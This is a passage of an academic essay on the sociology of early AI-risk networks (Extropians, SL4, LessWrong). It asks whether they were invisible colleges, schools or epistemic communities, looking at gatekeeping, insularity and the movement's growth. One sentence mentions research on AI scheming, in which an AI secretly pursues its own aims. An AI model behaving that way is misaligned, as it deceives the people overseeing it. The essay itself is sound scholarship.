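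*Academic Communication and Internet Discussion Groups* (Matzat, 2004) distinguishes between making a weak contact, exchanging papers and starting a collaboration. People often blur these distinctions when they say that a list "connected" its members. The Extropians list must have produced thousands of weak contacts. Yudkowsky and Goertzel's plan to read each other's work went further than a weak contact. Documented collaborations are much rarer, and most involve people who also met in person or worked for the same institute.

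Studies of academics suggest that this is normal. Matzat's *The embeddedness of academic online groups in offline social networks* used the observed behaviour of researchers in 49 discussion groups to test the idea that they answer questions partly to gain a reputation among colleagues. If so, they have more reason to help when the members of a list also belong to the same academic circles offline. The results gave the idea some support. In *Netting Scholars* (2001), Emmanuel Koku, Nancy Nazer and Barry Wellman studied two scholarly networks and found that people who saw each other often, or worked near each other, also e-mailed each other more, and that e-mail added to personal contact rather than replacing it.

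If the same was true of the Extropians, the most active correspondents would tend to be those who already knew each other from California, and the list would account for less of their ties. But both studies were of academics, who could already meet through departments and conferences. A programmer in a small town had no such circle, and the list may have been his only way to meet other members. Nobody can settle this from the messages alone, because they seldom show when two people first met.

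The economist Brad DeLong made a more personal case for blogs in a July 2006 essay for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. Outside the Beltway's *The Invisible College* quotes him as wanting "a larger college, an invisible college, of more people to talk to", although he already had a tenured post at Berkeley. Ideally, he would have had Paul Krugman three doors down the corridor. *In Praise of Blogging* (2006) adds that DeLong had found his invisible college through blogs in the previous three years. Hanson, another economics professor, started Overcoming Bias four months after the essay appeared.

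DeLong wanted people who would react to his opinions and whose opinions he could react to. This is part of what Crane meant, but it leaves out the shared research problem. He thought that academics who blog clearly think more profound thoughts and have more effect on the world. *Can Blogging Make You Smarter, Happier, and More Productive?* (2008) quotes his answer on whether they are also more productive as academics as "Maybe". Green (2007) reproduces another passage, in which DeLong defends blogs as part of a university's duty to inform public debate. That is a good reason to write one, but informing the public only requires an audience. Overcoming Bias also had an audience, but the ties between its two main authors are much better documented than any among its readers.

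### What a map of the ties would need

A proper map of personal ties would start with everyone who had written about AI risk, on the lists or elsewhere. It would record each kind of tie separately, with the two people, the direction, the date and the evidence for each tie. For example, it could include the fact that Goertzel had read *Coding a Transhuman AI* by October 2000, but not merely that he and Yudkowsky were both on SL4.

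An analyst would need a threshold for deciding when replies show that two people had discussed their work. She might require that each had answered the other in at least three threads about AI risk, and then check whether requiring two or five threads changed the results. She would also have to define the separate groups in advance, using employers or long-standing collaborations, because a computer looking for groups in the same replies would find some even if people had answered each other at random.

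Once the map was complete, she could use Crane's matrix method to find the indirect ties, then remove Yudkowsky and repeat the calculation. If the institutes and the main independent writers were still connected, the network did not depend on him alone. Doing this for 2000, 2005 and 2010 would show whether the links between groups were growing, and whether people formed ties before or after they started writing about the problem.

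The private material would be the hardest to get. It includes the decision theory list, personal e-mail and conversations at Foresight gatherings or in the Singularity Institute's office. Some participants may have kept their messages, and an interviewer could ask the rest Crane's own questions about whom they talked to and who influenced them. The interviewer would still have to mark the ties between many pairs as unknown, because Finney, Minsky and Vinge have died and others may no longer remember whom they were writing to in 1998.

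## Judging gatekeeping: an invisible college or a school?

Personal ties alone cannot distinguish an invisible college from a school, because the followers of one leader may also know each other well. Gatekeeping, or deciding who may speak in a network and whose work counts, is a better guide. Every research area does some gatekeeping, so Crane's distinction depends on whether the gatekeepers let in ideas and criticism from outside.

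### How science decides whose work counts

Scientists pass through several gates. Over the years of a doctorate, students learn which questions and methods other specialists take seriously. When they later submit papers to journals, referees advise the editors on whether to publish. Prizes and membership of academies later mark out an elite, from which editors choose many of their referees.

Zuckerman and Merton, in *Patterns of Evaluation in Science* (1971), trace refereeing to March 1665, when the Royal Society's council ordered that some members review the *Philosophical Transactions* before it went to press. Robert Boyle, who had written about the Invisible College nineteen years earlier, feared that people would steal ideas from his unpublished manuscripts. Printing a paper quickly gave him a public, dated claim to his work. A mailing list's archive also dates an idea publicly, but ideas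 can appear there without anyone having checked them first.

Zuckerman and Merton also studied the files of *The Physical Review*, the leading physics journal, from 1948 to 1956. They divided its authors into three ranks by their prizes and reputation. The journal accepted 90 per cent of single-author papers from the highest rank, 86 per cent from the middle rank and 73 per cent from everyone else. Physicists in the highest rank were only 12 per cent of the outside referees but made a third of the judgements.

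This elite does not seem to have favoured its own members. Referees accepted 58 per cent of papers when they outranked the author, 60 per cent when the two ranked equally and 59 per cent when the author outranked them. These figures are weaker evidence about the journal's two editors, who decided 87 per cent of the highest-ranking physicists' papers without an outside referee.

Crane examined editors' influence in *The Gatekeepers of Science* (1967), a study of social science journals. *From Manuscript Evaluation to Article Valuation* (Pontille and Torny, 2015) reports her finding that the range of institutions among a journal's authors depended strongly on the range among its editors. She also concluded that hiding authors' names from referees did not change the gap in publication between major and minor universities. This may be because editors prefer the methods and style they learned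 as students, which they can still recognise in an anonymous paper.

As Zuckerman and Merton point out, Crane's conclusion about anonymity was tentative because she counted published articles rather than submissions. A journal may publish few authors from minor universities because its editors reject their papers or because few of them submit any.

A later experiment avoided this problem. Snodgrass, in *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing* (2006), describes how the economist Rebecca Blank had the *American Economic Review* hide the author's name on every other paper it received for two years. Hiding names made no difference to the relative success of authors from the top departments or the lowest-ranked institutions, but those in between did worse, in some cases by more than seven percentage points. Respectable journals can therefore favour familiar people, so some favouritism on a mailing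 list would not be enough to make it a school.

A dissatisfied scientist can also appeal to the editor-in-chief, as Pontille and Torny note, or send the paper to another journal. Einstein sent one of his manuscripts to another journal after *The Physical Review* showed it to an anonymous referee without his permission. In a field with many independent editors, no single editor has the final say.

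### The Singularitarian charter

By the late 1990s anyone could subscribe to the Extropians list. Yudkowsky's list for Singularitarians, announced in April 1999, was much harder to join because he approved each member himself. In its charter, he offered membership to people with "time, brains, influence, or money" if they were practical, discreet, readable and dedicated to the Singularity.

He did not claim that these standards were fair. He explained that they depended on supply and demand, and that Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money. He would therefore require less dedication from "any random millionaire" who might be interested, and apply the strictest standards of intelligence and good manners to enthusiasts who had nothing scarce to offer.

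Applicants Yudkowsky did not already know could send him their intended first post, or a link to something that showed he should be begging them to join. Otherwise, they could describe their skills, resources and the projects that interested them, say how long they had known about the Singularity, and name Singularitarians or Extropians who would vouch for them.

Yudkowsky asked what applicants could do for a project, much as a company founder might, whereas a journal editor asks whether a paper is sound. He hoped to attract AI researchers, internet tycoons and science-fiction authors, but applicants did not need expertise in AI.

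The charter also barred members from debating whether the future they were working towards was desirable, and from discussing philosophy and ethics except briefly. If somebody posted an article, another member could reply and the author could answer, and then the exchange had to stop. Anyone who wanted to continue could move to the Extropians list or wait a week and write a full counter-article.

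Although a ban on questioning the goal looks like a school's rule, Yudkowsky called the excluded questions "entirely legitimate" and sent them to an open list that many of the same people read. He also said he had no authority to decide who was a Singularitarian and could only guess. The charter still let him remove members summarily, with no appeal. Outsiders with something important to say could ask him or another member to forward it, which he thought was one of the best ways for them to show that they belonged.

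### Topic moderation, votes and staff

SL4 had moderators too. When Yudkowsky announced the list's first online chat in 2002, he warned that they might moderate it too, though he had not decided whether live chat needed moderation. The list's focus on advanced subjects meant members usually avoided repeating the basics. This is reasonable on a specialist list, but it can shut out a critic who thinks the basics are wrong.

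LessWrong's voting system gave more people a say in how prominent a post was. Readers didn't have to explain their votes, and an author had nobody to appeal to. No leader could control the result alone, but a newcomer's argument still had to please people who already liked the site.

The site's staff took on more of the gatekeeping in 2023, when many people were joining to talk about AI. They announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that a moderator would have to approve new users' comments before these appeared by default. Users would also need a minimum number of karma points, probably between one and ten, before they could vote. They earn these points from other people's votes.

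The moderators expected contributors to have absorbed the principles in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of early posts on how to think well. They compared the site to a university, which does not admit everyone, and a newcomer's first post to an admissions essay. They held posts about AI to a higher standard because there were so many. One moderator suggested that people whose posts fell short should read for about 16 hours, think about one unanswered question for another four, and then write up the result.

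The same moderator drafted an explanation for people whose posts were rejected. Common reasons included bad arguments, unclear writing and failure to address replies already well known on the site. Authors could message the staff but might not get an answer. The team planned to display rejected posts publicly, with the reasons, so that anyone could check its decisions.

The moderators knew they might create an echo chamber, and admitted there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism". They said they tried not to reject posts just because they disagreed with them. One user wanted the moderators to make it clearer that newcomers could challenge the site's basic assumptions, as long as the newcomers didn't just repeat an argument that members had answered many times.

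Standards were higher still on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong for alignment research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article critical of the field, explains that authors must gain "significant trust" from existing members to join, which they can do by posting a lot of very good alignment work to LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough, so a professor with many refereed papers might still have to build a reputation on the site.

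| Venue | Who decided | Standard | Could an outsider appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific journal | Editors, usually with advice from referees | Sound work in the journal's field | Yes, or try another journal |
| Singularitarian list, 1999 | Yudkowsky | Usefulness and dedication to the Singularity | No procedure, but a member could forward a message |
| SL4, 2002 | Moderators | On topic and preferably advanced | Unknown |
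| LessWrong voting | Users, with a karma minimum announced in 2023 | Each voter's own | No |
| LessWrong's review of new users, from 2023 | Staff | Clear, well argued and aware of earlier discussion | By message, with no promise of a reply |
| Alignment Forum | Existing members and moderators | Trust earned by writing about alignment | No known procedure, but could post more work on LessWrong |

Written rules do not show whom these gatekeepers turned away or how often. Zuckerman and Merton could study rejection because *The Physical Review* had kept its correspondence about the papers it refused, but a mailing list's archive contains only the messages that got through.

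Even a high rejection rate would not be damning. Zuckerman and Merton report in *Sociology of refereeing*, a shorter account of their work, that humanities journals rejected a larger share of manuscripts than journals in experimental science, probably because scholars in the humanities agreed less about standards. Editors who reject most submissions would evidently rather lose some good papers than print bad ones. LessWrong's moderators made a similar choice in 2023, when they could not discuss every doubtful post with its author.

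If the rejected posts are available, a researcher could test for bias by mixing them with accepted first posts, removing the names and asking AI researchers who do not use LessWrong to rate the arguments. If the moderators rejected posts that disagreed with the site's prevailing views more often than other posts with the same ratings, they were probably filtering by opinion as well as quality.

### What Crane meant by a school

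According to Harvey, Crane drew on the psychologist David Krantz's research on the followers of B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards and punishments shape behaviour. Members of a school accept their leader's system of ideas uncritically. They reject outside influence and do not look to outsiders to confirm their work. If they start their own journal, they can avoid criticism from referees in other areas.

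Crane compared schools to religious sects. A sect breaks away from a church and builds a separate organisation around a part of doctrine that it thinks the church has neglected or misrepresented. It resists outside influence and quickly expels members who depart from its orthodoxy.

An invisible college may also have powerful leaders who recruit newcomers and influence what they work on. Unlike the leaders of a school, they talk to people in other areas and bring back ideas. Crane thought this exchange helped knowledge grow, while schools fragmented it. She associated long theoretical conflicts with fields that lacked a clear paradigm, or shared framework for research, and implied that such conditions produced schools. Early work on AI risk had no such framework, so a school there would not be surprising.

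A separate journal is weak evidence of a school by itself, because people may found one after established journals refuse their work. Krantz's article was about the "mutual isolation" of Skinner's followers and other psychologists, and mainstream researchers also kept their distance from AI risk. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". LessWrong's members could not have published in a journal of AI risk in 2009, because none existed.

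Harvey objects that the theory of invisible colleges neglects how groups enforce their norms. The theory also assumes that results become legitimate by circulating within the college. This assumption is a serious problem when applying the theory to LessWrong, where a post could circulate widely and win many votes without any outside expert examining it.

### The case that LessWrong was a school

LessWrong had a canon, the Sequences, written by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The site's core readings came to more than half a million words. In the 2023 census, 211 of the 552 people who answered the question (38.2 per cent) had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and another 117 had read about half or three-quarters. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel was also the most common route to the site, with 149 respondents (28.5 per cent) discovering it that way.

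These figures show how widely people read Yudkowsky, but Crane's definition of a school requires disciples who accept a leader's ideas uncritically. Economics students all read much the same textbooks without forming a school. Yudkowsky was also not the only widely read author, since 25 per cent of respondents had read all or nearly all of a collection of Scott Alexander's posts. Some respondents had read little or none of the Sequences, including 16 who had never heard of them. The moderators' expectations are better evidence of a school, because a newcomer who had not absorbed the founder's principles could have trouble taking part.

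The network also had its own venues. Members could publish on LessWrong, discuss the work on the Alignment Forum and, in a few cases, have Yudkowsky's institute issue it as a paper or book, without review by a referee from another field. Whatever the reasons for it, this arrangement is much like the one Crane described.

The closed groups that grew up around LessWrong seem to fit her comparison with sects even better. Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. The most notorious, the Zizians, are linked to six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, which tried to develop a complete theory of psychology, some staff came to believe in demons, and factions fought one another with occult rituals. Several people told Brennan that the Sequences provided the raw material for a cult, because they seemed to promise that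 readers could learn to think far better than everyone else and help save humanity.

Brennan belongs to the community and interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, which gave the investigation unusual access, though the interviewees included Brennan's former partners and former clients. In any case, the groups are poor evidence about LessWrong. In Crane's comparison the sect leaves the church, and LessWrong would be the church. Some people formed closed groups, but this does not show that those who stayed were closed to criticism. Also, few of the groups' activities had much to do with research on AI risk.

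### The case against

Hanson, Yudkowsky's most prominent colleague, disagreed with him in public for years. He doubted that one AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, and the two argued about it at length on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Neither persuaded the other, but Yudkowsky's institute published both men's arguments, whereas a sect of the kind Crane described would have expelled Hanson.

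LessWrong also gave prominence to a severe critic of the institute. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained there at length why he would not recommend donating to the institute. He argued that its plans might increase the danger from AI, that it had neglected the option of building AI as a tool that gives advice instead of acting for itself, and that it had achieved little. Users' votes made his post one of the highest-scoring in the site's history. The institute's director accepted some of the criticism of how it was run, while Yudkowsky wrote a detailed reply rejecting the argument about tools.

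Karnofsky's case is better evidence of openness than Hanson's, because Hanson had belonged to the same circle since the days of the Extropians. But it is only one case, and Karnofsky was a well-known figure who wrote carefully in a style that LessWrong's readers admired. An unknown critic with the same objections might have attracted little attention.

The reading recommended to newcomers even included disagreement. The moderator who drafted the 2023 guidance suggested that people who wanted to write about AI read Yudkowsky's pessimistic *AGI Ruin* together with a response by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. But Christiano was also an insider, and members of a group who argue with each other may still ignore everyone outside it.

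Members came from economics, philosophy, mathematics and programming, which gave them contacts in other fields. These contacts are evidence of an invisible college only if members used them. Hanson clearly did, since he based many of his objections on the history of economic growth.

Yudkowsky was also an unusual leader for a school. Brennan says he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and has kept his distance from efforts to build the community, including the organisation that now hosts LessWrong. This fits his later years better than his early ones, when he founded two mailing lists and the site itself.

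The signs of a school therefore mostly appeared at different times. Yudkowsky chose the members of the Singularitarian list in 1999, long before he wrote the Sequences. By 2023 the Sequences were a canon, but a professional staff ran the site. LessWrong probably came closest to being a school in its first few years, when Yudkowsky had just finished the Sequences and still had great influence over the site. But its users also voted Karnofsky's criticism to the top in those years.

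On this evidence, LessWrong had the venues and canon of a school but not a school's intolerance of dissent. It was more open to disagreement from people who knew its arguments than from people who did not. This limited its openness, though specialists in most fields are impatient with critics who have not read the relevant work.

### Is AI safety insular today?

People now make similar complaints about AI safety as a whole. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely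 about ethics and 609 as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking coauthors. They found that 83.1 per cent of the links joined authors in the same field. Five or fewer links connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers assigned the labels at random. The two fields are therefore further apart than chance would explain.

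They also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The 1 per cent of authors with the most links lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent with random labels, so most of this concentration arises because a few authors have very many co-authors. The two camps also overlap, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields.

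This is not enough to conclude that AI safety is a school. Ethics researchers collaborated within their own field almost as often, with 68.2 per cent of their collaborations inside it, compared with 73.5 per cent for safety researchers. The study includes only papers on safety or ethics, so it cannot show how often safety researchers work with other computer scientists on other subjects. Measuring co-authorship also misses what people learn from work in another field without writing a paper with anyone in it.

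The sample leaves out LessWrong posts and preprints, the activity that critics find most insular. The authors in it had published at established conferences, where people from outside their circle could judge the work.

Transformer reports that AI safety researchers often live near one another, socialise together and depend on the same few donors, so a small number of ideas can come to dominate. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, sometimes reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic work. Other critics compare research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, whose researchers saw what they hoped to see.

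Researchers have practical reasons for avoiding the usual publication venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, and some overworked referees use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Researchers throughout machine learning now rely on preprints, so AI safety is not unusual in posting work before peer review.

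Krueger listed three reasons safety researchers outside academia had given him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues: they were too busy, they did not know how to write such papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Lack of time or training would not make a group a school, but a lack of interest in talking to anyone else is much closer to what Crane meant by one. It would also keep out the ideas that an invisible college is supposed to bring in.

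### Why this is weak evidence about SL4

None of these findings can settle whether SL4 was a school. The papers Roytburg and Miller analyzed begin in 2020, long after the list became defunct. Hardly anyone on SL4 wrote conference papers, so the same method would find almost no links between its members, however much they talked to each other or to outsiders.

The causes of insularity have changed as well. Today's researchers can spend their careers among colleagues who share their concerns, paid by donors and companies. Most people on SL4 in 2002 must have spent their working days with others who had never heard of AI safety, which may have made them more open to outside ideas. But a small list with one dominant founder could also have been more closed than a field with thousands of researchers.

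Direct evidence from SL4 would be much better. Yudkowsky's dismissal of Minsky in 2000 suggests that he gave little weight to academic eminence, but in the same message he described a serious exchange with Goertzel, with whom he disagreed. Two exchanges are too few to characterise a list that lasted about a decade. A historian would need to find cases where someone from another field criticised an idea on SL4 and see whether its members changed their minds, answered the criticism or ignored it. Former moderators might also remember whom they removed and why.

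## Choosing among the other labels

"Invisible college" and "school" both come from the study of professional scientists. Other terms might suit the three networks better, but they would have to fit the same four facts. Many members had no credentials. Members often shared an identity, first as Extropians or Singularitarians and later as rationalists. On LessWrong, at least, they had common standards of argument. Some of the networks' ideas influenced AI policy, though only long after members first discussed them.

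### Experts whom governments consult

Policy researchers often speak of an "epistemic community", which the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined in *Introduction* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers in that domain need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project that they expect to improve human welfare. One of his examples was the group that worked to protect the ozone layer. Governments turned to this group because they did not understand the atmosphere well enough to know what was in their own interest.

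Haas thought that members' training, prestige and reputation gave them access to politicians, while their "professional pedigrees" helped to keep other people out. Members without credentials are therefore harder to fit into his concept than into Crane's. A productive writer with no degree can still belong to Crane's research area, but Haas's concept requires expertise that other people recognise, and few officials can have heard of SL4 in 2000.

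*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) argues for a broader concept of epistemic community. Cross points out that Haas never limited the concept to scientists, and she thinks diplomats, judges and military officers can also form epistemic communities, because professionalism holds the members together. This would make room for a philosopher like Bostrom or an economist like Hanson. It gives little reason to include the others, because there was not yet a profession concerned with the dangers of superintelligent machines that people could train for.

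Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from other groups by whether their members share both values and beliefs about causes. The early networks would have had trouble meeting this criterion even if every member had held a doctorate.

| | Shared beliefs about causes | Different beliefs about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Epistemic community | Interest group or social movement |
| Different values | Discipline or profession | Legislators and government agencies |

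The Extropians shared transhumanist values but disagreed about much else, including when and how the Singularity would come, so they belong with the social movements. SL4 is closer to an epistemic community because its subject was narrower. But Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about how quickly an AI's intelligence would grow, and the right precautions depend heavily on the answer. Haas allowed for intense debate inside an epistemic community but expected it to produce a new consensus. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over a similar question for years without reaching a consensus.

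The early networks also lacked a common policy project. The Singularity Institute wanted to build a benevolent AI rather than advise a government on regulating one.

They do better on Haas's test for telling experts from a lobby. He expected experts to withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, while an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over whaling, he contrasted whale biologists with the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners. Yudkowsky was recruiting people to hasten the Singularity in 1999, and later became one of the best-known people warning about it. He did not withdraw, but he changed his aims when his beliefs changed, which a lobby would be unlikely to do.

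The label fits much better in the 2020s, when governments wanted advice about AI. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was meant to stop the most powerful models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) traces this idea of safety to an intellectual tradition going back to transhumanism and to cybernetics, the early study of control in machines and animals. The governor vetoed the bill, so it is better evidence of influence on what legislators debated than of power over decisions. Research that Cross summarises suggests that epistemic communities are more persuasive when they try to shape the first debate on an issue than when they try to determine the decision.

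The sources of recognised expertise had also changed by then. Transformer points out that a university laboratory could have afforded to train the first GPT model, the forerunner of ChatGPT, but OpenAI trained it in 2018. A government that wants to understand such systems may have to ask people who work for companies, some of whom have never held an academic post. This adds to a concern raised by Ronald Krebs, one of Haas's critics discussed by Cross, who asked whether members might simply be pursuing their own interests. A safety researcher whose employer sells AI may give excellent advice, but officials have an obvious reason to ask the same question.

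Cross treats the strength of an epistemic community as a matter of degree. She would measure its professionalism by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and how strong their common culture is. LessWrong would score high on common culture from the beginning but low on training, at least until fellowships and jobs appeared. But cohesion alone doesn't make a group an epistemic community, since a choir also selects its members, meets every week and has a strong common culture.

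### How a group makes knowledge

A group can have an epistemic culture whether or not any government listens to it. Knorr Cetina (1999), in *Epistemic Cultures*, used the term for the practices by which a group makes and justifies knowledge. She observed laboratories in particle physics and molecular biology. The particle physicists belonged to huge collaborations and spent much of their effort understanding the errors of their detectors. The molecular biologists worked mostly at their own benches, and when a procedure failed, they tended to vary it and try again instead of finding out exactly what had gone wrong.

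Knorr Cetina studied professional scientists, but her concept concerns what people do rather than what degrees they have. It therefore suits LessWrong, where members had strong views about how to argue. *Rat Traps*, a critical essay by Han, who began reading rationalist blogs in 2015, describes some of the rationalists' habits. Writers open a post with its "epistemic status", a note on how confident they are. They like charts, numerical estimates and named laws, and they enjoy criticising themselves.

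SL4's members worked on machines that nobody could yet build, so they relied on thought experiments, program designs and role-playing exercises such as the AI box. These methods also look like the beginning of an epistemic culture, but it would take much more reading in the archive to know whether most members accepted them. The Extropians list covered topics as varied as tofu and Dyson shells, so its members probably did not judge every argument by a single set of standards.

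Knorr Cetina compared two sciences, which let her see what was distinctive about each. A similar study of LessWrong might give its writers and some academic AI researchers the same ten claims and ask what evidence would change their minds. If both groups named much the same evidence, LessWrong's special vocabulary would matter less than it seems.

Members of a community can also fail to follow its standards. One LessWrong user who had studied Alzheimer's disease in depth complained that others on the site held strong opinions about it after only superficial reading. This user had debated the subject in detail perhaps five to ten times, and reported persuading the other person every time that scientists understood the disease better than that person had thought. If the account is accurate, these people were willing to change their minds, as the site's norms require, but had been overconfident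 despite those norms.

Epistemic culture is less useful for studying relations between groups. In *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, Kruse and Silvast think Knorr Cetina's concept needs an addition to explain how people from different epistemic cultures work together. (Their "alignment work" has nothing to do with AI alignment.) Links between separate groups are central to Crane's concept, so even an excellent description of LessWrong's culture might not answer her question.

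### Why Ahmed and colleagues speak of both community and culture

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues combined the two terms in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They wanted to know how social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain the AI safety community. Their study is a qualitative description rather than a count of papers or ties. They first traced the origins of three ideas, effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and then analysed four places where people develop these ideas and pass them on:

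- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the online forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time, she reads papers on the forums about making such models safer. They think many real people have taken a similar path. The example shows why they studied the four sites together. People learn which problems matter and find an audience for their work in the same places where they are recruited.

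"Community" in their paper refers to the people who have come together around these ideas, and "culture" to how those people produce and justify knowledge. They use both words because they think the community and the culture sustain each other. The abstract for a talk Ahmed gave on the research at Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) describes an epistemic culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims", and says that people need to understand this culture to evaluate the claims. Understanding it can help people decide which claims to check most carefully, but it cannot replace the checking, because a forecast may be correct even if the forecaster badly wants people to act on it.

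Their definition of an epistemic community is also much looser than Haas's. It requires clearly defined values and methods of producing knowledge, but not expertise that outsiders recognise. LessWrong in 2009 could have met this definition but not Haas's, much as a network can meet the looser definitions of an invisible college but not Crane's.

Ahmed and colleagues date the community from the early 2000s, but most of their evidence concerns later years. Members of the older lists did some of what they describe. Extropians made forecasts in 1995, and SL4's members discussed one another's research. Career advice and prizes needed money, which arrived on a large scale much later. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise the Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for many projects in 2022 before going bankrupt.

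The paper received little attention on LessWrong. A user posted its abstract and introduction there and got three comments, none of which addressed the argument. One reader found the text hard to follow and could not identify its main point, the poster explained that someone else had written it, and the last comment was about formatting.

In a separate discussion, LessWrong users did dispute the idea of a single rationalist culture. One thought several distinct groups had merely picked up some of the same habits. Another no longer knew what the phrase referred to and listed more than a dozen possibilities, including the website, the Berkeley scene, Scott Alexander's fans and the AI safety field, where most people no longer seemed to think of themselves as rationalists. A third called it just another science-focused culture.

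These comments count against Ahmed and colleagues' claim that the overlapping communities have merged into one. So does LessWrong's 2024 census, in which fewer than a quarter of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community. The evidence is more consistent with several groups that share forums, donors and some members.

People also disagree about who belongs to AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and argue that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about the field. That definition would include people who study biased algorithms, whom Ahmed and colleagues treat as a separate community. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* calls the field "an intellectual community", a vaguer label that avoids the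 problem.

Ahmed's view sounds harsher in the summary of a Computer Says Maybe podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, according to which the community sustains itself through its own repeated sense of urgency. People who spend all day with alarmed people may well become more alarmed themselves. But to show that they are too alarmed, a critic would have to show that the danger is smaller than they think, which requires technical arguments about AI as well as a study of its critics.

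### A movement against prevailing opinion

In 2005, the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a general theory of scientific/intellectual movements. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) explains that they meant collective efforts to pursue a research programme or "projects for thought" against resistance from other scholars. A movement has a fairly coherent programme, which its members organise to promote, and it lasts for a limited time. It is political in that its success would redistribute attention, jobs and money within a field.

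The people around SL4 and the Singularity Institute fit this description well. They wanted AI researchers to treat safety as part of designing an AI, and they founded an institute to promote the idea. Most academics ignored it or considered it fringe. The Extropians were also a movement, but for transhumanism in general. LessWrong contained part of the AI safety movement, along with much else.

Frickel and Gross's first proposition is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals are unhappy with the main ideas of the day. Yudkowsky had no such status in 2000. This makes the case unusual but does not disqualify it, because the proposition is about what makes movements likely and is not part of the definition of a movement.

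Frickel and Gross also argued that a movement can start when new kinds of people enter a field and reject its assumptions. Their example was the women and African American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the accepted ideas did not match their experience. Self-taught writers on AI were newcomers too, but the comparison is limited because most members of SL4 argued with AI researchers from outside the field instead of entering it.

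According to the remaining three propositions, a movement is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources, places where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits, and a way of presenting its ideas that appeals to people already in the field. AI safety acquired all three over time. Bostrom's institute gave it a base at Oxford, donors supplied money, and the Singularity Institute's fellowships brought in possible recruits. Members also argued about how to present their ideas, including whether to use the term "AI risk".

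The institute was trying to change a field, so its director had good reason to be interested in the theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Frickel who might use this sort of research. Frickel thought the most obvious users were experts who wanted to change the direction of their field. In his view, a good idea is necessary but not enough, and ideas win when their supporters build networks and alliances, so it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science.

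The theory's weakness is its breadth. Understanding Society describes it as a set of generalisations about what helps or hinders movements, with too little on how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. The blog even suggests that the small, dissatisfied group of scholars who share its preferred approach to explanation might be a movement in the making. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he wanted more comparative studies because single cases reveal little about general conditions. The three networks would make a useful comparison, since they shared members but differed in funding, subject and openness.

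### Subcultures in cities and in physics

Sociologists have never agreed on what a subculture is, according to Grinnell College's *Subcultural Theory*, and some think the concept is no longer useful. A workable definition is a group that sets itself apart from its surroundings by its own norms, language, identity and meeting places.

*Toward a subcultural theory of urbanism*, by the sociologist Claude Fischer (1975), explains why such groups flourish in cities. Polis (2011) illustrates the theory with beetle collectors. If one person in a thousand collects beetles, a town of 12,000 has about a dozen collectors, while a city of three million has 3,000. The city's collectors can support clubs and meetings, which attract more collectors from elsewhere. NPTEL's *Module 3*, a lecture on urban sociology, adds that in Fischer's theory the growth of subcultures encourages new ones to form.

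A mailing list can do much the same for people who live far apart. Suppose one person in 100,000 wants to discuss superintelligent machines. A city of three million would have only 30 such people, who may never meet, but 300 million internet users would include 3,000. SL4's origin fits the rest of the theory, since the Extropians list had already gathered enough enthusiasts to make a more specialised list worth starting. LessWrong's users later reversed the process by moving to Berkeley to be near people they had met online.

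This theory does not depend on credentials. It explains how people with a rare interest found one another and why they might value belonging, but not why legislators, who ignore most subcultures, later took their ideas seriously.

Peter Galison, a historian of physics, uses "subculture" for groups inside science. His *Trading with the Enemy* (2010) describes scientific subcultures as roughly shared ways of handling practices, with the values, symbols and meanings that go with them. He found three in physics: theorists, experimenters and instrument builders. Galison notes in *Trading Zone* that they have their own journals, conferences and summer schools, and that many universities admit graduate students specifically as theorists or experimenters.

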